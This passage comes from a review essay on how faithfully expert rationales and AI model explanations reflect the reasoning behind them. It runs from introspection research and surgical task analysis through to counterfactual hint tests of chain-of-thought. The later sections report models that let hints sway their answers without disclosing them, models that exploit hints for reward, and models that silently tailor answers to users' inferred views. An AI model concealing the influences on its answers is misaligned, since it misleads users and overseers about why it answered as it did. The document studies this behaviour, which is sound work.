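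A more basic limitation is that most of the people in these experiments were students, shoppers and passers-by, not experts in what they were judging. The Canadian study of referrals for heart patients is more directly relevant to expert rationales, because it compared the effect of a patient's sex on physicians' decisions with the physicians' own accounts. But it is one small study of one kind of decision. The experiments on lay people therefore give a reason to check expert rationales, but they don't measure how often those rationales are wrong.

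### What passes through attention

All of the experiments above asked for reasons after the choice, and Ericsson and Simon thought this was a large part of the problem. *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) uses a simple model of memory to explain what people can report. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to or has just attended to, and people can put those things into words. They can't report anything that never passed through attention, and if asked about it anyway, they have to work out an answer instead of remembering one.

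People can report only the steps they were aware of while thinking. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can tell you that they got 315 from 7 times 45, then 450, then 765. But they can't tell you how they knew that 3 plus 4 is 7, because they recalled it without any intermediate steps. Similarly, people recognize a familiar face at once without noticing which features they used.

As people practice a task, they become able to report less of how they do it. A beginner has to attend to each step, but with repetition the steps become automatic and only the result reaches attention. Ericsson and Simon conclude that a novice may be able to report a process that an expert can't. Experts may therefore be least able to explain the most skilled parts of their work, even though we consult them for that skill.

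People's actions can also be more accurate than their descriptions. Wilson and Dunn describe experiments in which joggers said a hill was steeper after a long run than they had before it. But when they tilted a board by hand to match the slope, they were accurate both before and after the run. The system that guides movement was evidently more accurate than the one that produces verbal judgments.

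Ericsson and Simon used their theory to reinterpret a classic result in Nisbett and Wilson's review. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to fasten a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly under a third of them mentioned this hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

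According to Ericsson and Simon, readers had overlooked a detail in Maier's results. The people who didn't recall the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did report the hint. The theory predicts this, because a sudden recognition leaves nothing to report. But another of Maier's findings gives more reason to doubt people's reports. He gave some participants a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord, and then the useful one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the useful one hadn't. The theory can explain why they didn't remember the real cause, but instead of saying they didn't remember, they gave a wrong one.

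Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, what they plan and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that their own theory says people can report exactly these things. The two sides still disagree about whether people can also observe the processes that lead from one intermediate result to the next.

The evidence that people report their reasons accurately is strongest for simple tasks with explicit rules. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Schwartz in which people sorted cards and gave a reason each time. The reason fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. People could have invented a reason to fit each placement, so the result doesn't prove that the stated reasons determined where the cards went. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that what people say and what they do are generally unrelated.

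The theory also predicts that thinking aloud, which means saying whatever passes through your mind as you work without trying to explain it, will slow people down a little but won't change how they think. It predicts that asking people to explain themselves will change their thinking, because they have to produce information they would otherwise have ignored. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested this by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while working with people who worked in silence. Every method made people slower. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well they did (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence.

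This meta-analysis is encouraging for thinking aloud, but it measured only whether talking disturbs performance. A person could perform normally while giving a patchy or mistaken commentary. The finding about explanations is just as relevant to expert rationales. An expert who has to explain her reading of an X-ray may read it more carefully than usual. Her answer is then more likely to be right and her argument more likely to be sound, which makes her rationale a better reference for both but a poorer record of how she normally reads X-rays.

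The rationales in *CheXthought* probably fall in between, since the radiologists spoke while they examined the image but had a framework to guide them. If the framework prompted a radiologist to comment on a possibility she would otherwise have skipped, her rationale includes a thought she would not have had outside the study.

### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons have to explain procedures to trainees, so they are a good test of the claim that experts can't report their practised skills. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) cites research in several fields suggesting that experts often omit critical judgments and decisions when they describe a task. When surgeons in the study described how to insert a shunt (a tube that carries blood past an injury), they left out nearly 70% of the decision steps. Structured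 interviews recovered more of these steps.

These interviews are a form of cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes the expert through a task step by step and asks what she has to decide at each point and what she bases it on. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) made this comparison in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*. They filmed three colorectal surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, in front of a trainee. They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and could add anything missing. An interviewer then went over the videos with them, and the team used the interviews to build checklists of the essential steps and decisions.

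| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an account of how to do them | Decision points mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Their department considered all three outstanding teachers, and they knew that the researchers were studying them. They still left out decisions that were not obscure, such as whether the bowel was clean enough to examine and how hard the surgeon could push without causing harm.

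However, only three surgeons took part, and one person did all the interviews. The checklist came from those same interviews because Sullivan and colleagues found no established gold standard for the procedure. If all three surgeons failed to mention something, the list would miss it too, and the true omission rate would be even higher. On the other hand, a persistent interviewer might lead a surgeon to describe a smooth movement as a "decision" that the surgeon never consciously made.

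A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), dealt with part of this problem by using interviews with three outside surgeons to help build the reference list. Three other experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. While teaching, they omitted on average 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, although the list had only five decisions. In their own interviews, the three who taught described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

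Sullivan and colleagues explain such omissions by saying that experts have lost access to the automated parts of their skill. The interviews cast some doubt on this, because if the right question brings a step back, the surgeon hadn't lost it completely. She may have needed a cue to remember the step, or she may have worked out what any surgeon must decide at that point. The advice is equally useful to a trainee either way. But the difference matters to someone who wants to know what she was thinking during the operation, since a step she worked out afterwards may never have crossed her mind at the time.

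Showing experts a recording of the work can give them cues without suggesting the answers. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* describes interviews in which nine experts on heart bypass operations responded to video clips. They identified 137 distinct items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. The list does not show which items anyone thought of during a given operation, but it contains far more than one surgeon is likely to volunteer.

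If one of the cricothyrotomy experts had written the reference steps unaided, more than half of the full list would have been missing. Including the missing steps would not have raised a model's step recall, and a model that omitted the same steps as the expert could have scored 100%. Pooling several experts' interviews would fill many of these gaps.

### When an expert's report deserves trust

The experiments and think-aloud records suggest that whether to believe an expert's account of her own thinking depends mostly on when she gives it. She should give it while she is working or within moments of finishing, when she still has access to what she was attending to. Later, she will have forgotten some of it, and both theories predict that she will fill the gaps with what usually happens in such cases.

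An expert is also more likely to describe her reasoning accurately when the work proceeds in steps she has to attend to. A radiologist who checks the size of the heart to decide between pneumonia and heart failure can say that she did so. She will have much more trouble saying what made a patch of lung look abnormal in the first place, because she recognized it without consciously working through steps. Her rationale for a difficult case may therefore be more informative about her thinking than her rationale for an easy one, which she may have settled at a glance and then written up as if she had reasoned through it.

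Finally, the interviewer should ask what she considered, not why she reached her answer. A competent doctor can always justify a diagnosis when asked "Why pneumonia?", so it is better to ask for a memory, as in "What went through your mind as you looked at this?" Ericsson and Simon add that leading questions yield weaker evidence than open ones. If she says yes when asked whether she thought about heart failure, she may just be agreeing that a good radiologist would have. If she brings it up herself, and the recording shows her cursor moving to the heart at that moment, her report is harder to explain unless the thought occurred.

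Even a report that meets all of these conditions is more reliable for what it includes than for what it omits, as the psychologist Karl Duncker observed in 1945. This is compatible with the Plymouth finding that GPs were more reliable about the cues they hadn't used, because the GPs were making a different kind of claim. They were saying afterwards what had influenced them, whereas when a doctor mentions family history while thinking aloud, we learn only that she thought about it.

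Few of the rationales that benchmarks use come close to meeting these conditions. Clinicians who write case reports look back over days or weeks of reasoning to justify a diagnosis they already know. Their stated reasons are about the weakest evidence an expert can give of what they were thinking at the bedside.

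## How far experts agree, and whether their rationales carry the answer

Most benchmarks compare a model with one rationale per case, taken from a single expert or merged from several. If two competent experts would point to different evidence, the model's score depends partly on which experts the researchers asked. Researchers can measure how much this matters by having several people annotate the same cases.

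### Experts who mark different evidence

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of social media posts in which annotators had labelled each post and highlighted the words that supported their label. In one, three people labelled each of about 20,000 English posts as hateful, offensive or neither. In the other, two experts labelled each of about 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians as offensive or not. Agreement below is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overlap is the share of all marked words that the annotators had in common.

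| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the label | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on the highlighted words | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Overlap between highlighted words | 0.35 | 0.67 |

These averages include people who chose different labels and so had reason to highlight different words. In one English post about immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and shared five of the six words they marked between them, an overlap of 0.83. The third chose "offensive", and her overlaps with the other two were 0.56 and 0.44. Overlap among people who choose the same label is probably higher than these averages, though one post doesn't establish a pattern.

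Lawyers agreed much less about evidence. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human rights convention that the applicant had invoked, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the text they based the prediction on. Across 76 case-article pairs, kappa for the highlighted words averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

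The instructions explain part of the disagreement, because they didn't distinguish an applicant's main allegations from secondary ones. Agreement averaged only 0.09 on allegations that the court's database had left out, which were mostly secondary, compared with 0.28 on the rest. Agreement was also lower when the facts took up more paragraphs. Clearer instructions would presumably help, but the convention's wording is deliberately abstract, so lawyers can often justify the same outcome in more than one way.

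Xu and colleagues compared how closely the two lawyers' highlights matched when they predicted the same outcome and when they predicted different ones. Agreement averaged 0.34 in one group and 0.23 in the other, but it's unclear which group is which, because their definition of the groups contradicts their interpretation of the result. On their interpretation, the lawyers agreed more about the evidence when they predicted different outcomes, perhaps because they noticed the same facts and drew opposite conclusions from them. If that happens often, two people can highlight identical text and still reason quite differently.

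Xu and colleagues also tested six models, whose highlights scored only 0.09 to 0.12 for agreement with each lawyer's. This is poor, but the lawyers scored only 0.24 for agreement with each other, which is a fairer comparison than a perfect score of 1.

### What changes when the disagreement stays in

Researchers often merge several people's highlights by majority vote, which discards any word that only one of three annotators marked. Muscato and colleagues also kept the disagreement, so a word marked by two of the three counted for more than a word marked by one. They scored models on their overlap with the majority's words and on how well the models ranked words by importance.

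The two scores often ranked the models differently. On the English posts, one model had an overlap of only 0.14, near the bottom, but a ranking score of 0.75, close to the best score of 0.80. Another had a respectable overlap of 0.50 but the worst ranking score, 0.24. Across the models, the two scores correlated at 0.01 for English and 0.35 for Portuguese.

Besides the spread of human opinion, another possible cause is the cut-off that researchers use to decide which words the model selected. They need one to calculate overlap, but not to calculate the ranking score. A model that ranks the words well can therefore get a low overlap just because the cut-off is in the wrong place. On the Portuguese comments, the same model came first on both scores. The safest conclusion is that a model's position can depend heavily on how researchers turn human highlights into a score, even when the highlights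 are the same.

### Giving credit for every answer an expert chose

Medical schools have a method of scoring that accepts disagreement from the start. A script concordance test describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a new finding. The examinee says how the finding changes the suggestion, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced doctors takes the same test, and the credit for each answer depends on how many of them chose it. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual rule:

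$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{panel members who chose this answer}}{\text{panel members who chose the most popular answer}}$$

Suppose a patient may have a blood clot in the lung, and a blood test comes back normal. Of ten panel members, six answer −1, three answer −2 and one answers 0. An examinee earns 6/6 = 1 for answering −1, 3/6 = 0.5 for −2, and 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for 0. The other two answers earn nothing.

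Under this rule, a randomly chosen member of this panel would earn 0.77 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17), but a model that always guessed the panel's most popular answer would earn 1. Over a whole test, that model could outscore the individual doctors who set the standard just by predicting the majority answer well.

Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 panel members for important exams and warn that panels of fewer than ten are less reliable. They value some disagreement because questions on which the panel differs somewhat better separate experienced examinees from inexperienced ones, but they treat very wide disagreement as noise. The scores still measure agreement with a group of doctors. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect pooled expert opinion and not an external standard.

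Some answers can also earn credit without any reasoning. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, calculated that someone who answered 0 to every question would score 52 or 53 out of 100 on each of three published tests. Medical students who took one of those tests properly averaged 51.6. The researchers found no sign that real examinees used this strategy, and removing most of the questions whose most popular answer is 0 would defeat it. But the test would then no longer measure whether people can recognize an irrelevant finding, an important part of diagnosis.

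### Is distance from the panel an error?

McCoy and colleagues applied this method to language models in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. An earlier version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten medical datasets and comparison groups totalling 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 senior physicians. According to PcMed Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Models matched or beat the students on several tests but didn't reach the level of senior residents or senior physicians. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

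Models tuned for reasoning lost points by choosing −2 and +2 too often, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that they were overconfident. They may well have been, but the lower scores could also reflect a different use of the scale. A model that answers +2 when most doctors answer +1 still agrees with them about the direction of the evidence. Lubarsky and colleagues found that students, residents and panel members all tended to avoid the ends of the scale. If students do this as much as experts, it may be a habit people have with rating scales more than a sign of good medical judgment. McCoy and colleagues also report models revising their judgments in response to irrelevant findings, which is harder to excuse.

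*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful measure of ordinary disagreement among doctors. The researchers built 194 cases from real emergency-room records and asked how each new piece of evidence changed the likelihood of several competing diagnoses. Two emergency physicians answered separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers collected 2,555 annotations, including the rationales and final rankings. They scored models against the settled answers and penalized larger gaps more heavily, rather than using a large panel to award partial credit.

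The two physicians gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Their rankings of the possible diagnoses at the end of each case correlated at 0.77, while the rankings from eight models correlated with the consensus rankings at 0.44 to 0.63. The comparison isn't exact, because the physicians were compared with each other rather than with the consensus. It still suggests that the models differed from the physicians by more than the physicians normally differ among themselves, so legitimate variety probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

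This is much less clear for a single step in a single case. Mehandru and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right diagnosis but some of its scores differed from the physicians', which they call incorrect intermediate reasoning. Since two physicians give different scores almost half the time, a one-point difference is weak evidence of a mistake. It is more serious if the model scores a finding as making a disease more likely and the physicians score it as making the disease less likely. Even then, someone would have to examine the medical evidence to decide who is right.

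### Do the highlighted words carry the answer?

Even when experts agree, their rationales may not contain enough to support the answer. If the rationales are highlighted words, researchers can test this by giving a model different parts of the text and measuring how much its confidence in the answer falls. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. DeYoung and colleagues used comprehensiveness to test models' own highlights.

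Suppose a model's confidence in its answer changes as follows:

| Text the model receives | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Only the rationale | 0.85 |
| Everything except the rationale | 0.55 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because the model's confidence drops a lot without the rationale and only slightly with the rationale alone.

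In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), Carton, Rathore and Tan ran these tests on human rationales from six datasets, covering tasks such as fact-checking, judging film reviews and spotting personal attacks. They report sufficiency as 1 minus the fall, so that higher is better, and the example above would score 0.95. Human rationales often did poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested, average comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler and less accurate models.

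Some of the failures were the annotators' fault. For a fact-checking claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator highlighted the evidence for the date but not the album's title. The model's confidence fell nearly to zero when it was given only the highlighted words. In another case, a comment contained two insults and the annotator marked just one. The marked insult was sufficient on its own, but deleting it made almost no difference because the other remained. Low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't always mean that the marked words are bad evidence, and the same would be true if a doctor cited only one of two positive tests.

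In other cases the rationale was adequate, but the model failed to get the answer from it. One text said that a man "sits" on a couch, and a second said that he was "laying down". The annotator highlighted those words, which are all a person needs to see the contradiction, but the model hadn't learned the relationship between them. Models trained on complete texts may also handle fragments badly because their training included no fragments. Carton and colleagues therefore recommend also training models on the rationales alone, to test whether a model could get the answer from them.

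A model's default answer can distort the scores too. Annotators had nothing to highlight in comments without a personal attack, so those rationales were often empty. The model already strongly favoured "no attack" on a blank input, which made the empty rationales look almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each result with the model's confidence on a blank input. In the example above, the uncorrected sufficiency is 0.05 whatever that confidence is. But if the blank-input confidence were 0.50, the full text would add 0.40 and the rationale alone would preserve 0.35 of that, or about 88%. If it were 0.80, the full text would add only 0.10 and the rationale would preserve half.

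These tests can show that a model doesn't rely on the words a person marked, but not whether the person did, because nobody deleted anything from the text the person read. Giving a rationale to another person is a more direct test of whether it is enough for people. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, did this with ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One lawyer highlighted the facts that supported the court's finding of a violation, and a second lawyer saw only the highlights and judged whether they were enough to infer one. The researchers report that the human highlights were far more sufficient than those from two automatic methods. However, the first lawyer already knew the outcome, as people who write case reports do.

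*ER-Reason* provides some of the best evidence that expert rationales contain something useful. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Thinking the physicians' rationale for the current piece of evidence, its accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, and it reached 88.1% when the model also had the rationales for all the earlier steps. All eight models improved. Mehandru and colleagues say that the rationales added no new clinical information, only explanations of why the evidence mattered. But one of their example rationales includes the judgment that a blood clot in the lung is the least likely diagnosis. Part of the improvement may therefore come from reading the physicians' conclusions, and the researchers acknowledge that the rationales may just have directed the models to the right candidate. Rerunning the test without the sentences that state a verdict would help separate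 the effect of the conclusions from that of the explanations.

### Agreement and faithfulness on the same models

Agreement with human rationales would at least be a convenient proxy for faithfulness if models' explanations became more faithful as they came to resemble those rationales. The two studies from 2024 reached different results. Brandl and Eberle found no clear link between agreement and faithfulness, while *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* found a positive correlation across a small number of models.

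More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Muscato and colleagues measured both overlap with human highlights and comprehensiveness. On the English posts, the model with the highest comprehensiveness (0.48) had an overlap of only 0.14, while the model with the highest overlap (0.56) had a comprehensiveness of 0.38. Across all ten versions in their main results, the correlation between the two measures works out at about −0.1. On the Portuguese comments, one model scored highest on both measures, and the correlation across nine versions is about 0.8.

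These correlations rest on very few models, and one or two of those models account for much of the Portuguese result. The researchers had also trained many of the models to pay attention to the words people marked, and used that attention as the explanation. They caution that attention may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the English result clearly shows models becoming more similar to people without their explanations becoming more faithful on a standard test.

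Namazov and colleagues asked a lawyer to judge explanations that score well on faithfulness. They trained a model to predict whether the court would find a violation and used two automatic methods to extract the model's reasons. The better method, MaRC, scored 0.61 on corrected sufficiency and 0.78 on corrected comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen words. Yet in seven of ten cases, the lawyer thought MaRC's highlights neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to infer one. The lawyer thought the same of the other method, ISR, in nine of ten cases.

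Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, but their examples suggest another explanation for at least some of the lawyer's verdicts. Many highlights were fragments, such as a date missing its first digits or a verb without a subject, and nobody could judge a legal argument from those. The lawyer may have been rejecting how the methods cut up the text, regardless of what the model found important in it.

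MaRC's high scores should also be discounted somewhat, because it searches for words that do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. When the researchers deleted each method's top-ranked words and retrained the model, ISR did better than MaRC, and a simple attention-based method did best. So the study shows that an explanation can do well on a common test of faithfulness and still be useless to a lawyer, but not how faithful the explanations were.

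### When the expert's answer is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the official answer is right. A rationale for a wrong answer is a poor reference, however many experts find it convincing. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent test of that assumption. Specialists wrote its 2,500 very difficult questions and supplied the answers and rationales.

FutureHouse, a research organization, audited 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI system that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later ran their own checks and found an error rate of 18%. The figures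 differ partly because the two groups judged differently when an answer is wrong, but even 18% is high for an answer key.

The way the makers chose questions probably contributed. They wanted questions that the best models of the time got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer meets that condition easily. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong answers, that models "fail" all of these, and that they fail 20% of the sound questions. The share of wrong answers among the questions that survive is then

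$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 0.21$$

so an error rate of 5% becomes 21% without anyone getting more careless. Careful review could have caught many of these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

FutureHouse responded by releasing a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis (October 2026) uses in its index of model performance. Other critics have found rationales that don't match their answers, a problem that checking the answers alone would not reveal.

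## Tests that change the input and check the explanation

A close match between a model's explanation and an expert's doesn't show whether the stated reasons produced the model's answer. Researchers can test this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature of a case and check whether the explanation mentions that feature. This method, which Nisbett and Wilson used on their shoppers, doesn't use an expert's rationale.

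### How the test works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a feature that might influence the answer, such as a hint that the answer is C.
2. Give the model each question with and without the feature, and record its answers and explanations.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the one the feature favours.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases name the feature.

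Suppose researchers add a hint to 1,000 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer on 300 of them and mentions the hint in 75 of those 300 explanations. The disclosure rate is 75/300, or 25%. This calculation leaves out the other 700 questions because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Some of the 300 switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question can change between runs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints to the right answers, those 16 switches would have looked like hidden influence.

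Researchers can correct for this by rerunning the questions without the hint. If 60 of the 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option anyway, the hint accounts for only about 240 of the 300 switches. The disclosure rate is then 75/240, or about 31%, assuming none of the 75 explanations came from a chance switch. According to METR, researchers at Anthropic later used a different correction, which treats a guessing model as equally likely to pick any option. This correction is too small if the model has ruled out two of the four options and is guessing between the others.

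### What recent models disclose

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are models that anyone can download and that write a long chain-of-thought before answering. They answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions with six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. One type only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. The other five added text, and they switched the model's answer in 10,276 cases:

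| Hint | What the added text claims | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | The question's data file lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
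| Unethical | Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models were not clearly more open than smaller ones. Young didn't subtract chance switches but used settings that minimize randomness, so there were probably fewer than in METR's rerun.

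These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another. For the professor hint, a method that began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said" gave a rate of 97.3%, but a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%. The two rates can differ because an explanation can mention the professor's opinion and still present the answer as independent of it.

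Users also learn much less about what influenced an answer if they see only the final answer and not the chain-of-thought. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains-of-thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognized, although final answers may leave out the hint just because they are brief.

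In ordinary use, the text that influences a model's answer rarely states that answer outright. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested more realistic cues on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Their questions had no agreed answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was the user's leaning, for instance liberal or conservative. Some prompts summarized it, while in others the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, a program the model calls to fetch information. An explanation counted as disclosing the influence only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

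All 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool rather than a user message, and less when they had to infer the preference. The gap in disclosure between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When the preference was both inferred and delivered by a tool, about a quarter of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers matched it without any record of a decision to do so. Telling models to state how each source shaped their answer narrowed the gap in these unrecorded matches between tool outputs and user messages for seven models but widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded matches became more common with user messages.

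Chance could explain some of the matches here too. The cues favoured each side equally often, so a model that took a side regardless of the cue would match it half the time. The actual share of matches was between 43% and 58%, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no side without the cue, which helps but doesn't rule out coincidence. A coincidental match comes with no recorded decision, so it looks like hidden influence. If tool outputs have less influence on models, more of the matches there would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

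Neither study tested the leading closed models, so these rates may not apply to the systems that most people use.

### Where the test came from

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains-of-thought in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young describes it, they added features to the input, such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains-of-thought didn't mention them. In another task, models had to choose between two people in an ambiguous story. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence that could favour either person, so a model that had relied on a stereotype could cite that evidence instead.

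The best-known disclosure rates come from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which introduced the six types of hint that Young reused. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure a little before the improvement levelled off. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

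Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found a disclosure rate of 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the company serving the model may have updated it. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so it would be a mistake to quote either figure as a measure of DeepSeek-R1's honesty.

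### Measuring how much each feature matters

Other versions of the test don't depend on hints. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted ordinary words into the input. In one case, a model read that a man in a black suit was playing an instrument, and had to decide whether this implied, contradicted or was neutral toward "A tall person in a suit." It correctly answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction". That answer is sensible, since the suit is black, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

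Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 32 insertions per case on small models trained to explain themselves. They counted the cases where at least one insertion changed the answer but didn't appear in the explanation. The worst result on each of three datasets was 37%, 52% and 59% of cases. The researchers point out that these figures don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because their search was designed to find failures.

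A model could pass this test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which would then always mention the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, prevented this by checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They also measured how far each insertion moved the model's probabilities, not just whether the top answer changed. In a question with two options, an insertion that raises one option from 1% to 49% has an effect of 0.48, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% has an effect of 0.02. The older test would have counted only the smaller effect, because only that insertion changed the answer.

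Their score is the correlation between the size of an inserted word's effect and whether the explanation mentions that word. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, scored up to 0.41 on sentence pairs like the one about the suit. It scored at most 0.08 on a set of common-sense questions, although its explanations for those questions had looked better on the older test than its explanations for any other task. Those explanations repeated much of the question, so they mentioned nearly every inserted word, whether or not it mattered. Step recall has the same weakness when a long text covers every possible reason.

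Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, replaced single words with concepts, such as a patient's vital signs or a job candidate's age. A language model lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions, each with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ is the average change in the model's answers over those versions:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_k)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

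Here $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the changed versions, $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer to the original, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are, with 0 meaning identical. The researchers also calculate $\mathrm{EE}(x, C)$, how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

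$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{CE}(x, \cdot),\ \mathrm{EE}(x, \cdot)\big)$$

This is close to policy capturing, with CE in the role of the fitted weights and EE in the role of the stated weights. It also has the same weakness. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" as an option:

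| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
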